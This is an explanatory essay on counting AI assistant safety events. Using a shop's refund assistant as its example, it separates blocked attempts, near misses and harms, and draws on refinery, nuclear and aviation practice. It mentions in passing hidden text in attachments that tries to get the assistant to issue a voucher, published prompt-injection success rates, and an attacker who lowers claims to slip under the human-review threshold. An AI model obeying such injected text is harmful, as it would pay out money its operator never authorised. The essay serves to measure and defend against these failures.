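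Practice on shared cases looks more promising. In *A framework to assess patient-reported adverse outcomes arising during hospitalization*, pairs of reviewers at first agreed on 52% to 75% of cases, with kappas of 0.14 to 0.33. After they rated cases again, they agreed on 85% to 87%, with kappas of 0.62 to 0.76. Reviewers who revisit a case may move towards each other's answers, so this is weak evidence that they would agree on new cases. *A Comprehensive Overview of Medical Error in Hospitals* describes a better test, in which two researchers discussed 300 reports until they agreed on all of them. One then classified the rest, and the other independently classified a tenth. Their kappa for the type of incident was 0.73. The test did not include people who had skipped the discussion, so it is unclear how much of that agreement the discussion produced.

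Experience with AI incidents supports the same conclusion, though it has been measured less. Paeth and colleagues report that CSET's annotators disagreed less as the team refined its definitions, examples and procedures and added questions that directed attention to the essential details. Some disagreement remained, partly because annotators had different cultural and personal experiences. Intangible harms were especially difficult because it is hard to know whether they occurred or only could have.

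This is a reason for the shop to use a few yes-or-no questions in a fixed order. Did part of the system go wrong? Did a listed outcome occur? If not, did a barrier stop it? Doubts belong in the confidence column, so that "probable" does not become another class to argue over. Once a month, two employees could sort the same 50 entries separately, compare their answers and write up each disagreement as an example for the next person. If they keep confusing the same two classes after several months, the owner should change the definitions that separate them or merge them.

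## How mixing blocked attempts with harm distorts the figures

Staff can sort every event correctly and still publish a misleading figure if they add the classes together. A total of blocked attempts, near misses and incidents depends mostly on how often people ask the assistant for things they should not get, so it can rise even in a year when the assistant became much safer.

### Why the total can double while harm falls

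A harmful attempt is a request or action that would lead to an unacceptable outcome if nothing stopped it. Call the number of such attempts A. If each one has to pass k barriers with catch rates c1 to ck, the number that reach someone is

reached = A × (1 − c1) × (1 − c2) × … × (1 − ck)

Each bracket is the share that one barrier misses. Two barriers that catch 90% and 80% miss 10% and 20%, so together they let through 2%. The formula assumes that the barriers fail independently.

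Suppose a supplier rents one assistant to 400 shops. In one year, customers ask for 10,000 refunds they are not owed. The next year they ask for 20,000, and the supplier has improved its barriers in between.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful attempts | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Catch rate of all barriers together | 95% | 99% |
| Stopped | 9,500 | 19,800 |
| Wrong payments | 500 | 200 |
| Combined total | 10,000 | 20,000 |

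The combined total doubled because attempts doubled, but wrong payments fell by 60% because the share of attempts that got through fell from 5% to 1%. Even with twice as many attempts, any catch rate above 97.5% would have brought wrong payments below the original 500.

The total can also fall while harm rises. If attempts fall to 8,000 in the third year and the catch rate falls to 90%, the total drops by 60% while wrong payments quadruple to 800.

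The total is useless for judging the barriers because the attempts they stop and the attempts they let through always add up to A. The supplier could have switched off every barrier in the second year and still reported 20,000.

The number of attempts is still useful. If it doubles, the supplier may need more reviewers, or may discover that somebody has posted a refund trick online. But it measures how often people try to misuse the assistant, not how much harm results, so it needs its own line in the report.

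### False blocks and wrong payments that nobody finds

Real logs are harder to interpret than the table because barriers also refuse legitimate requests. Suppose customers make a million legitimate requests each year, and the stricter barriers wrongly refuse 1% of them instead of 0.1%. Wrongful refusals then rise from 1,000 to 10,000. The headphone shop's owner listed a wrongful refusal as an unacceptable outcome, so the supplier's total of unacceptable outcomes rises from 1,500 to 10,200. The stricter barriers prevent 300 wrong payments but add 9,000 wrongful refusals, or 30 for each payment prevented.

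False blocks can also make a barrier look better than it is. If the software logs every refusal as a harmful attempt caught, it will record 29,800 catches in the second year, a third of them refusals of customers with a good claim. The supplier would calculate a catch rate of 99.3%, slightly above the true 99%.

Wrong payments that nobody finds have a similar effect. Suppose staff find only 150 of the 500 wrong payments made in the first year, or 30%. The supplier would put its catch rate at 98.4% when it was really 95%. If staff find 90% in the second year because of better auditing, the recorded number rises from 150 to 180, although the real number has fallen from 500 to 200.

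A barrier's log does not show what the barrier missed, so the supplier has to check approved requests as well. Random checks give only a rough estimate. In the second year, a random sample of 5,000 approved requests would contain about one wrong payment on average. If staff found none, they could be 95% confident only that there were fewer than about 600 wrong payments that year, which would not rule out an increase on the year before.

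A cheaper method is to send 1,000 ineligible requests from test accounts and count how many the assistant pays. But requests written by staff may be easier to catch than a fraudster's.

### Barriers that fail together

Suppose two barriers each catch 90% of 10,000 attempts. If they fail independently, 100 attempts get past both. But suppose 200 of the attempts involve orders whose delivery date is wrong in a record that both barriers use, and all 200 get through. If each barrier still catches 90% overall and they fail independently on the other attempts, about 265 attempts get past both.

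The supplier can allow for this by measuring each barrier only on the attempts that got past the ones before it. A reviewer who catches 90% of all bad refunds in a test may catch a much smaller share of those that a permission check missed, since these are likely to be harder to catch. With catch rates measured this way, the formula holds whether or not the barriers are independent.

### How much automatic monitoring misses

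Sidhu and colleagues cite the finding that people reported 38.3% of AI cloud incidents, which is based on Microsoft's records for June 2020 to February 2024. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) found that engineers and customers reported only 13.7% of incidents in Microsoft's other cloud services.

This is partly because the AI services were new. Almost half were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of service. Microsoft had about 26 different monitors for every 100 AI incidents that monitors reported, compared with 74 for its other services.

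Chen and colleagues found that users often report "invalid inference", in which the service returns a bad answer without an error. A monitor that checks only whether the server responded would record that as a success.

False alarms also made up 11.0% of the AI incidents the monitors reported, compared with 3.8% of the other incidents they reported. Adding monitors alone would therefore not make the count reliable.

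For a shop's assistant, 38.3% could easily be too low. Only 14.5% of the severe incidents that Chen and colleagues studied closely involved invalid answers. The rest were slow or failed services and failed deployments, which software detects more easily. The percentage also covers only reported incidents, so it excludes failures that both people and monitors missed.

An operator can estimate how many failures nobody found by comparing two lists. Suppose the supplier's monitors find 60 false answers, customers report 40, and 20 appear on both lists. The monitors found half of the answers that customers reported. If they also found half of all the false answers, there were 120 in total, and 40 are on neither list. The estimate is probably too low, because customers and monitors both tend to catch the most obvious errors, so the lists overlap more than they would by chance.

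### A "breach" in which no data leaves

A badly chosen label can mix blocked attempts with harm before anyone counts them. *Deontic Knowledge Graphs for Privacy Compliance in Multimodal Disaster Data Sharing* (Echenim and Joshi, 2026) describes a prototype that decides whether a disaster agency may share items such as aerial photographs and survivors' records. The prototype can allow a request, block it, or allow it after encrypting the file or removing something from it. Whenever it blocks a request for personal data, it creates a record of the type "PersonalDataBreach".

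Most readers would take "breach" to mean that someone obtained the data. In a test with 24 requests, the prototype logged six breaches, all for requests it had blocked. One was for a record that was not in the database, and another contained a malformed address, so it is hard to see what either could have leaked.

The opposite error may be more serious. The prototype logs a breach only when it blocks something, so a request it wrongly allowed would leave no breach record, even if personal data got out. This could happen with photographs. The prototype removes hidden data, such as where a picture was taken, and marks the picture as anonymised, but it cannot yet blur faces.

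Logging blocked requests is useful because it can expose someone who keeps asking for data they aren't allowed to see, or a rule that is too strict. Echenim and Joshi also attach a reason to each record, such as "no permission", so an auditor who opens one can see what happened, but someone who sees only the number of breaches cannot. Calling the record a "blocked request" would solve the problem without losing any information.

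### Incidents out of how many uses?

Even an accurate count of outcomes means little without a denominator, the number of occasions on which the outcome could have occurred. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) gives four reasons reported AI harms might double in a year: systems are failing more often, people are reporting more, detection has improved, or use has doubled. Each calls for a different response, but the count alone doesn't show which applies. Regulators can calculate crashes per million miles for self-driving cars, but for most other uses of AI nobody records a comparable measure of use.

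The right denominator for a harm rate is not always obvious. For health care, Santoro considers counting model outputs, clinicians' decisions in response to AI recommendations, and patient encounters in which an AI system is active. Each would give a different rate for the same harms.

The headphone shop has the same choice. Suppose that in September its assistant sends 12,000 messages in 3,000 conversations. Customers make 400 refund requests, 60 of them ineligible, and the shop wrongly pays two.

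| Denominator | Rate of wrong payments |
|---|---|
| 12,000 messages | 0.02% |
| 3,000 conversations | 0.07% |
| 400 refund requests | 0.5% |
| 60 ineligible requests | 3.3% |

All four rates are correct, but a shop that wanted to look safe would publish the first. The last rate best shows how well the barriers work, because only an ineligible request can end in an ineligible payment. False statements can occur in any conversation, so the number of conversations is a better denominator for them.

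An average can also hide a group that the assistant treats badly. Santoro wants health-care rates broken down by race, gender, insurance status and type of care. Suppose the shop wrongly refused six of September's 340 eligible requests, a rate of 1.8%. If four of the six came from the 40 customers who wrote in poor English, the rate for those customers would be 10%, compared with 0.7% for everyone else.

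A rate alone does not show that the AI caused the failures, so the shop would have to compare the assistant's rate with that of staff who handle similar requests.

### What AI companies publish about misuse

Anthropic publishes enforcement figures every six months. Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. Anthropic (2025) reported 690,000 for the same months a year earlier, so bans rose more than sixteenfold.

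All four of Santoro's explanations are possible here, and a fifth is that Anthropic listed more grounds for a ban in 2026 than in 2025. In 2025 it named only breaches of its usage policy, while in 2026 it also listed breaches of its terms of service and of its rules on supported regions. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals*, a person can lose an account for opening it in an unsupported location, so a ban is not evidence that anyone attempted harm. Anthropic doesn't give the number of users or conversations alongside the bans, so nobody can calculate a ban rate from these figures.

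The figures on appeals are more informative. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, or about 11%. In the previous six months, it received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans, or about 3%. Some reversals may concern bans from an earlier period, and Anthropic may have reversed others out of leniency. Still, the number of overturned bans can serve as a rough published count of false blocks, though it is probably too low because some people who lose an account by mistake never appeal.

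A ban may also come after the damage. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes how accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network, used ChatGPT to write batches of comments that other accounts then posted on X and Telegram. OpenAI banned the ChatGPT accounts, but the comments had already reached the public, so logging the case as a blocked attempt would be wrong.

A company doesn't always find the misuse itself. The investigation of a Cambodian group that used ChatGPT in romance and investment scams began with a lead from WhatsApp (OpenAI, *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation*, 2026). A ban also doesn't show that the harm stopped. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) acknowledges that such groups seldom stay on one platform and may use several AI models.

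Developers also publish success rates for prompt injection in *system cards*, the documents that describe a new model and its test results. These rates estimate the share of attacks that get past the defences, which is 1 − c in the formula. But testers choose the attacks, and real attackers can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

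| Figure | Closest class | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 11.4 million banned accounts | Mixed: some misuse stopped early, some after it reached people, and some rule-breaking with no harm in prospect | How many people attempted harm, or how many succeeded |
| Anthropic's 42,000 overturned bans | False blocks | How many wrongly banned users never appealed |
| Anthropic's 15,079 child-safety reports, January to June 2026 | Detected attempts, mostly uploads of known abuse images | Whether the assistant added to harm that had already happened elsewhere |
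| OpenAI's Rybar comments | Reached the public | Whether the comments changed anyone's mind |
| A prompt-injection success rate | Test result | How often real attackers try, or what they gain |

Even figures of the same kind can be hard to compare across reports. Anthropic's child-safety total was 5,005 "pieces of content" for the second half of 2025 and 15,079 "reports" for early 2026. One report might cover several images, so these totals don't establish that the problem tripled.

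A running total has similar limits. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says the company had disrupted over 40 networks since February 2024. A network could be a handful of accounts or hundreds, and nobody knows how many the company missed.

### Four tiers from the oil industry

Oil refineries have had a standard way to keep these classes apart since 2010. After an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, US investigators called for better measures of *process safety*, which concerns leaks, fires and explosions. Some companies had been judging it by their records on ordinary workplace accidents, such as falls. The American Petroleum Institute (API), an industry body, responded with *Recommended Practice 754*, now in its third edition, which sorts the measures into four tiers.

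| Tier | What it covers | Possible equivalent for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A release of material with the gravest results, such as a death or more than $100,000 of fire damage | The assistant leaks the whole customer list |
| 2 | A release with lesser results, such as a minor injury or $2,500 to $100,000 of fire damage | The shop pays one ineligible refund |
| 3 | A challenge to the barriers that stopped short of Tiers 1 and 2 | The permission check rejects a refund that the model wrongly drafted |
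| 4 | How well the company runs its safety system, such as whether staff complete their training on time | The share of the assistant's policy documents that are up to date |

Tier 3 includes "demands on safety systems", the occasions when a device such as a relief valve has to act, along with failed inspections, small leaks and readings outside safe limits. API regards Tiers 1 and 2 as suitable for nationwide public reporting and Tiers 3 and 4 as internal measures. According to API (2024), the lower tiers depend too much on the individual plant to be compared across the industry, and its yearly survey does not collect them.

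For Tiers 1 and 2, API divides by the hours people worked:

rate = events × 200,000 ÷ hours worked

The rate is the number of events per 200,000 hours worked, which represents 100 workers for a year, according to Keim, who testified for API. A refinery with two events in a million hours has a rate of 0.4, and one with two events in half a million hours has a rate of 0.8. API says an indicator is statistically valid only if it has a consistent definition, enough data and a fairly stable group of reporting companies. AI misuse reports rarely meet all of these conditions.

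An event can reach the upper tiers without injuring anyone. A large enough leak counts as Tier 1 even if it never catches fire, and so does a precautionary evacuation of the neighbourhood. A relief valve that opens as designed can also cause a Tier 1 event if it vents enough material to an unsafe place. The shop likewise treats a wrongful refusal as an outcome that a barrier caused.

The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an engineers' organisation, gives more detailed rules for Tier 3 in *Process Safety Metrics* (2018). It separates demands on the safety system in which the system worked from those in which part of it failed but the result stayed below the Tier 2 threshold. It counts a demand on a mechanical shutdown system only if the signal was valid, which excludes false alarms. If an inspection finds a tank wall too thin in twenty places, the plant records one event. CCPS also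 warns that near-miss reports may rise at first because staff have become more alert.

In a refinery, a safety system usually acts because something has already gone wrong, so CCPS's *Process Safety Metrics Guide for Leading and Lagging Indicators* (2022) treats its activation as a sign that an earlier layer was weak or failed. This part of the scheme does not carry over to AI assistants. A shop's assistant can refuse a thousand hopeless requests in an afternoon without any part of it having failed. If the shop counted those refusals in Tier 3 with the near misses, they would far outnumber and obscure them, so blocked attempts need a separate table.

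### A sample report for the shop

The headphone shop could report September's figures in three tables. Staff compiled the figures on 14 October, after checking all 400 refund decisions against the order records and reading 200 randomly chosen conversations out of 3,000.

The first table covers outcomes that reached someone.

| Outcome | Known cases | Out of | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ineligible refund paid | 2 | 60 ineligible requests | The shop lost £190 |
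| Eligible refund refused | 6 | 340 eligible requests | Five customers got their money late, and one is still waiting |
| False statement about the shop's terms | 5 | 3,000 conversations | One customer lost £15 |
| Another customer's details shown | 0 | 3,000 conversations | None |

The next lists near misses by the barrier that stopped them.

| Barrier | Near misses | Barriers still to come |
|---|---|---|
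| Permission check | 9 | The reviewer for four, none for five |
| Reviewer | 1 | None |
| Filter for false statements | 11 | None |
| Privacy filter | 2 | None |

The last covers blocked attempts.

| Attempt | Number | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Ineligible refund request that the model refused | 48 | 60 ineligible requests |
| Hidden text asking for a voucher, which a filter removed | 7, five of them from one sender | 210 attachments |

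A shop that added everything together would report 91 incidents, although only 13 outcomes reached someone. Most of those 13 were wrongful refusals or false statements, which a count of blocked fraud would not include.

The tables also show what happened to the 60 ineligible requests at each barrier. The model refused 48 and drafted refunds for the other 12. The permission check stopped nine of those and missed three. One of the three was for less than £100, so the shop paid it without review. The reviewer stopped one of the remaining two and approved the other. In the formula, the model missed 20%, the check missed 25% of what was left, and the review stage missed two out of three, which gives 60 × 0.2 × 0.25 × 2/3 = 2 ineligible refunds paid.

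The five false statements are almost certainly an undercount. Customers reported four, and staff found the fifth in a sample of 200 conversations. That rate suggests about 15 in the whole month, but a sample this small is also consistent with as many as 80. The shop should print the estimate and its range beside the five known cases. It should also say who noticed each one, since its own monitoring found none of them.

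Each event counts in the month when the outcome reached someone or a barrier stopped it, even if staff learn of the event later. The shop could publish its figures two weeks after the month ends, revise them once after 90 days, and keep the first version beside the revised one. It should make more serious corrections, such as reclassifying a leak that staff had logged as a near miss, without waiting for the revision.

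Reclassifying an event can change the denominators too. Suppose a customer proves in November that his order had the wrong delivery date and that he was owed one of the nine refunds the permission check rejected. The check's near misses fall from nine to eight, and wrongful refusals rise from six to seven. The number of ineligible requests also falls from 60 to 59, and the number of eligible ones rises from 340 to 341.

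With numbers this small, the shop should compare whole years rather than single months. If it averages two wrong payments a month, chance alone will produce four or more in about one month in seven.

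## Whether near misses foretell harm

Once near misses have their own table, someone has to decide how thoroughly to investigate each one. The usual argument for investigating them is that small failures are a sign of large ones to come. This argument goes back to H. W. Heinrich, an American pioneer of workplace safety, who estimated in 1931 that of every 330 accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Safety trainers often draw these figures as a triangle with the major injury at the top.

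People have read several claims into the triangle. The weakest is that harmless accidents outnumber harmful ones, which few would dispute. A more useful claim is that a workplace with many small accidents is more likely to have a serious one later. The strongest is that small and serious accidents have the same causes, so preventing the small ones will prevent the serious ones in proportion. If near misses predict harm but have different causes from it, the headphone shop can treat a jump in near misses as a warning, but shouldn't expect fixing its refund policy to prevent a leak of customer records.

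### Where Heinrich's ratio came from

Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, describes failed attempts to find the research behind the ratio. A co-author of a later edition of Heinrich's book told Manuele that he'd had only the earlier editions to work from. Heinrich gave few details. He admitted that there were few records of minor injuries, let alone of accidents that injured nobody, and he didn't put the number of cases at more than 5,000 until the fourth edition, in 1959. If the ratio held among them, over 4,500 must have been accidents without injury. Manuele doubts that anyone had kept that many files on such accidents.

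Heinrich also kept changing his description of the 330 accidents. In 1931 he said they all had the same cause. In 1941 he instead called them "of the same kind", and in 1950 he added that they involved the same person. He reported no new data to explain the changes. Manuele tests the later wording on a construction worker who backs into an unguarded opening on the tenth floor. By Heinrich's ratio, the worker would have a 10 in 11 chance of escaping unhurt.

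Many people who quote the ratio misread "major injury" as a death or a crippling injury. Heinrich meant any injury that an employer reported to an insurer or to the state, and most of those were not even fractures. Manuele mentions a safety director who thought one death and 30 lost-workday injuries confirmed the ratio, although Heinrich would have counted all 31 as major.

These objections show that nobody can verify the ratio, not that small accidents teach us nothing. But even if Heinrich's data were perfect, a constant ratio would be strange for an AI assistant. If barriers catch 95% of the model's bad refund drafts, there are 19 near misses for each wrong payment, and if they catch 99%, there are 99. The ratio depends mainly on how good the barriers are, so the shop shouldn't use one from a 1920s factory.

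### Do small and grave failures share causes?

US insurance data suggest that serious accidents become rarer more slowly than minor ones, though the two should fall at the same rate if they have the same causes. Manuele cites figures from the National Council on Compensation Insurance comparing workers' claims in 1999 and 2003. Claims of all sizes became less frequent, but claims under $2,000 fell about three times as much as claims between $10,000 and $50,000, and about five times as much as claims above $50,000. This is good evidence against a proportional fall, but weaker evidence that the causes are unrelated, because expensive claims also became rarer and some of the fall in cheap claims could be due to workers no longer filing them.

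A popular national comparison of injuries and deaths is less convincing. EHS Today's *New Campbell Institute Report Reinvents Safety Triangle* reports that recordable injuries fell from 8.5 per 200,000 working hours in 1993 to 3.0 in 2016, while deaths at work reached an eight-year high of 5,190. But the injury figure is a rate and the death figure is a count, which can rise because more people are working. An eight-year high also doesn't show whether deaths were higher or lower in 2016 than in 1993.

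The best evidence for Heinrich's triangle comes from mining. *Examining Factors That Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) found that US mines with more low-severity incidents were more likely to have a death later, and that the link weakened as the incidents became less severe, as the triangle would suggest. The data covered 27,446 mines from 2000 to 2012, most of them sand and gravel mines, according to *The safety triangle*, an ISHN interview about the study. A follow-up, *Heinrich Revisited* (2020), found that lower-severity incidents could predict deaths at the same mine in a later year, though with significant caveats.

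However, Yorio and Moore found that the triangle's shape depended on how they divided incidents by severity. They tested whether the triangle exists, not whether small and fatal accidents have the same causes. A badly run mine may have both loose handrails and unsupported roofs. Its record of cut hands would help predict a roof fall, even though fixing the handrails would not prevent one.

Both sides can therefore be right, because small failures can show which workplaces are dangerous without showing what will go wrong there. Manuele, who has reviewed more than 1,700 incident investigation reports, says many serious injuries come from unusual combinations of causes that rarely appear in the records of common accidents. He makes an exception for frequent accidents that involve a powerful source of energy, such as moving vehicles or live electrical equipment, because these may be signs that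 a severe injury could happen.

The shop could apply the same exception to what its assistant can do. Fifty rejected refunds of £40 are little help in judging whether the assistant might email the customer list to a stranger. The shop learns much more from a single blocked email with the list attached, because it shows that the assistant can get most of the way to the worst outcome the owner listed. So the shop should sort near misses by the worst result that could realistically have followed, and not treat the largest group as the most urgent.

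### How the US nuclear regulator grades an event

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) examines events individually, so it doesn't need a ratio. It estimates the probability that each event would have ended in core damage, meaning serious damage to the reactor's fuel. It set up the programme in 1979, shortly after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island.

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains the procedure. A contractor reads the event reports that plants must file and screens out about 85% of them. For the rest, analysts either do a simple calculation or adjust a computer model of the plant to match the event. The model contains the sequences of failures that could damage the core, with a probability for each failure. Equipment that failed in the event counts as failed. Equipment that worked, or wasn't needed, keeps its usual chance of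 failing. This last step matters most because if analysts treated equipment that worked as certain to work, every event that ended well would get a core damage probability of zero.

The calculation takes one of two forms, depending on whether anything disturbed the reactor:

- If something did, such as a sudden shutdown or a loss of outside power, the NRC calculates the *conditional core damage probability*, the chance of core damage given that disturbance and the failures that came with it.
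- If equipment was broken but nothing had yet called on it, the NRC calculates the *increase in core damage probability* over the period when the equipment was out of action.

In the shop's terms, an event with broken equipment and no disturbance is a hazard, and one that began with a disturbance may be a near miss. The NRC calls either one a *precursor* if the result is at least one in a million, and a *significant precursor* if it is at least one in a thousand. The threshold is sometimes higher for disturbances, because the NRC also compares them with a standard set of cooling failures at the same plant. For example, a transformer fire shut down the reactor at the Waterford plant in Louisiana in March 2024. The NRC put the chance of core damage at six in a million, below Waterford's threshold of 18 in a million for such events, so the fire did not count as a precursor.

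A small fault can become serious if it lasts long enough. Suppose an emergency generator fails its monthly test, and engineers conclude that it would not have worked at any time since the previous test. If the plant's other generator was out for maintenance for five of those days, neither generator was available, though nobody at the plant would have noticed anything wrong. Analysts calculate the risk for those five days separately.

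An event's grade can differ greatly from what its outcome alone would suggest. In 1994, operators at the Wolf Creek plant in Kansas carried out two operations at once, which the rules did not allow, and drained 9,200 gallons of water from the reactor's cooling system. They saw the problem immediately and closed a valve, and the remaining water warmed by 7°F. The NRC put the chance of core damage at three in a thousand, which made the event a significant precursor. At the extreme end, *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that campaigns on nuclear safety, mentions a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. The NRC estimated in 1982 that another fire disabling that much equipment would have a 39% chance of damaging the core.

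Grading also shows how misleading a simple count can be, since a count gives every event the same weight. According to NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), US plants had 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024. Two of them, both losses of outside power, accounted for about 65% of the total risk. On average, each of those two carried about 67 times as much risk as each of the others.

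The main weakness is that the probabilities come from a model. The NRC acknowledges that most of its plant models leave out fires or floods that start inside the plant, so analysts have to judge those risks separately. Core damage is also so rare that the NRC can't compare its estimates with the number of accidents that follow. If the model is right, the method shows how close an event came to core damage, but it doesn't prove that precursors foretell accidents.

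### Grading the shop's near misses

The shop can do a rough version of this calculation. Suppose the permission check and the reviewer each miss 10% of bad refunds. If they fail independently, an ineligible £180 refund drafted by the model has a 1% chance (10% of 10%) of being paid. If the reviewer misses half of the bad refunds that the check missed, the chance is 5%. If she misses all of them, perhaps because she relies on the same wrong delivery date, the chance is 10%, the same as with no reviewer.

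The table grades four events, assuming independence.

| Event | What had failed | What could still stop the payment | Chance of a wrong payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model drafts a £180 refund and the check rejects it | The model | The check and the reviewer | 1% |
| The model drafts a £65 refund and the check rejects it | The model | The check | 10% |
| The check allows a £180 refund and the reviewer rejects it | The model and the check | The reviewer | 10% |
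| Both allow a £150 refund, but the bank's systems are down | The model, the check and the reviewer | Only a rare fault at the bank | Almost 100% |

The grades in the first two rows reflect the chance that the check could have failed, even though it worked. The NRC treats equipment that worked the same way. The bank outage, which fitted neither class in the shop's log, has the highest of the four grades.

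The real failure rates may be far higher than the assumed 10%. In September the check missed three of 12 bad drafts, and the reviewer approved one of the two that reached her. At those rates, a £180 draft had a 12.5% chance of ending in a wrong payment, rather than 1%. The counts are much too small for a precise estimate, but the owner's first guess seems to have been optimistic.

Hazards should be measured by how much they raise the chance of harm. Suppose a software update switches off the permission check for five days, and in that time the model would draft, on average, one ineligible refund small enough to skip the reviewer. If such drafts arrive at random, losing the check raises the chance of at least one wrong payment over the five days from about 10% to 63%. If no customer happens to ask for a refund that week, an outcome-based log and the near-miss register would both be empty,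 even though the shop had no protection against small wrong payments for five days.

The NRC grades every event against one outcome, but the shop also has to consider how bad each outcome would be. A 1% chance of losing £180 is an expected loss of £1.80, whereas a 1% chance of leaking every customer's address could justify a week's work. The owner could screen events as the NRC does, giving most near misses a single line in the log and fully investigating only those with a high grade or a very bad possible outcome. She would still want to review the low-graded ones together now and then, because fifty near misses at 1% each are about as likely to produce a wrong payment as one at 40%.

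This approach also avoids the weakest part of Heinrich's theory, the assumption that a small failure has the same cause as a disaster. Someone has to trace how a specific failure could have led to a specific outcome. If no plausible sequence connects them, the near miss is not a warning of that outcome.

### Why a stopped sequence is only partly a success

When a barrier catches a bad refund, the barrier has worked but another part of the system has failed. A manager who records only that the system worked leaves out that failure. The wording of the log can even change whether a sensible person becomes more or less confident in the barriers.

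Suppose a new owner doesn't know whether her two barriers are strong, each missing 10% of bad refunds, or weak, each missing half, and thinks the two equally likely. The check then lets a bad refund through and the reviewer catches it. If she reads only "bad refund stopped" in the monthly summary, her confidence that the barriers are strong should rise from 50% to 57%, because two strong barriers stop 99% of bad refunds and two weak ones stop 75%. If she reads that the check failed and the reviewer caught the refund, her confidence should instead fall to 26%, because that happens 9% of the time with strong barriers and 25% of the time with weak ones.

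So the same event is reassuring or worrying depending on how much of it the log records. A summary that reports only successes will leave the owner more confident after every near miss, including those that should alarm her. She might then raise the limit for human review from £100 to £200, reasoning that the shop has had dozens of near misses and never lost much.

A lucky escape deserves even less credit, because the bank would have been down that evening however good or bad the barriers were.

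The shop should probably still thank the reviewer for a good catch if it wants her to report the next one. But the log entry should have one line for what worked and another for what failed, and the event should stay open until someone has dealt with the failure. Wolf Creek's operators also reacted well, but the NRC still gave the event one of its most serious ratings.

### What reporting schemes have delivered

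In December 1974 a TWA airliner crashed on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots had misunderstood an ambiguous clearance from air traffic control. Another airline had already had a very similar near miss and warned its own pilots, but nobody had told TWA's pilots.

The crash led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the US aviation regulator. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew report close calls in confidence and usually have some protection from penalties. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* says the system has received over two million reports since 1975, regularly warns the industry about hazards, and has found information unavailable elsewhere. These are real benefits, but none of them is a measured reduction in accidents. Flying has become much safer since the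 1970s, but aircraft, training and collision warnings have also improved, so it's hard to say how much the reports contributed.

From 1988 to 1994, NASA received 34,404 reports of aircraft that had climbed or descended past their assigned altitude. Because reporting is voluntary, NASA treats a figure like this as a minimum and warns against using it for statistics. A minimum can be enough to show that a problem exists, but not whether it is getting worse.

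A similar scheme for US railways, also run by NASA, has done badly. Only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some of those left because they thought it was ineffective. So aviation's two million reports may owe as much to the airlines' willingness to take part as to the form or the database.

The evidence from hospitals that near misses foretell harm is limited. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites a hospital study in which less than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm and 82% caused none. The paper uses these figures to show that most safety incidents are near misses. But "no harm" also covers errors that reached a patient who happened to be unhurt, so the 82% doesn't measure how many errors a barrier stopped. The paper mentions an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful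 events, but this upper limit is compatible with almost any ratio. It also cites research suggesting that reducing near misses can reduce harm. To use that finding, a hospital must first know whether its near misses have become rarer or its staff have just stopped reporting them.

Better reporting can increase the number of near misses in the register even as near misses become rarer. If the shop's reviewers report 20 of their 100 catches one year and, with a simpler form, 30 of 60 the next, reports rise by half although there were fewer catches. A manager who treats the increase as a failure may discourage staff from reporting. A manager may also mistake a drop in reports for progress when staff are reporting less because somebody was disciplined.

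The owner can tell the difference by measuring what share of events people report. The owner could pick 50 refunds that reviewers rejected, check how many were near misses, and see how many of those appear in the register. Aviation researchers did something similar for collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife, and estimated that 91% were reported to the regulator. Counts of reviewers' catches and customers' complaints depend on people's willingness to fill in a form, but a software barrier can log its catches automatically.

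### What carries over to AI assistants

Ortega (2025) argues in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* that nuclear power, aviation and some biological research are good templates for advanced AI, because all of them could cause thousands of deaths in a short time. His proposal covers only threats of that size. Even for those threats, similar stakes don't show that near misses are as informative for AI as in those fields. AI systems would also have to fail in similar ways from month to month, as reactors and airliners mostly do.

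His definition of an incident is more useful to an ordinary business than his comparison. A developer would write down its reasons for believing a system is safe to release, and any event that weakened one of those reasons would count as an incident. The shop could do this on one page. If the owner has written "the reviewer opens every order before approving a refund", a near miss in which the reviewer approved a refund without opening the order is important even if the sum was £101. It shows that one of the shop's assumptions was wrong, whether or not it resembles a future disaster.

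The nuclear method fits attackers badly. NRC excludes security-related reports from its precursor programme. Unlike a pump that fails, a fraudster tries again and learns from each refusal. Suppose the reviewer stops his £180 claim, and he works out that claims under £100 never reach her. He next claims £95, which faces only the permission check, and he can keep trying until a claim gets through. The shop should therefore grade a blocked attack by the easiest route still open to the attacker, not the route he tried first.

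Models also change faster than reactors do. In its review of 2015 to 2024, the NRC found no new ways for components to fail, which is one reason a ten-year trend in precursors is informative. A supplier can replace the model behind a shop's assistant overnight. The new model may stop misreading dates but start promising vouchers, so catch rates measured in March may be wrong in April. Each log entry should record the version of the model and of its instructions, and the shop should mark any change of model on its trend lines.

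Staff can rerun an AI assistant's near miss, which they could not do with a reactor's, by copying the conversation into a test system where no money can move and running it 200 times. If the model drafts the bad refund in 140 runs, the shop has found a common fault, but if it does so only once, the original event may have been a fluke. Staff can also run the same drafts through the permission check to measure how often it would have failed, instead of guessing 10%. The test is less reliable when it involves a human reviewer, who may remember the case, or an attacker who would have changed his approach.

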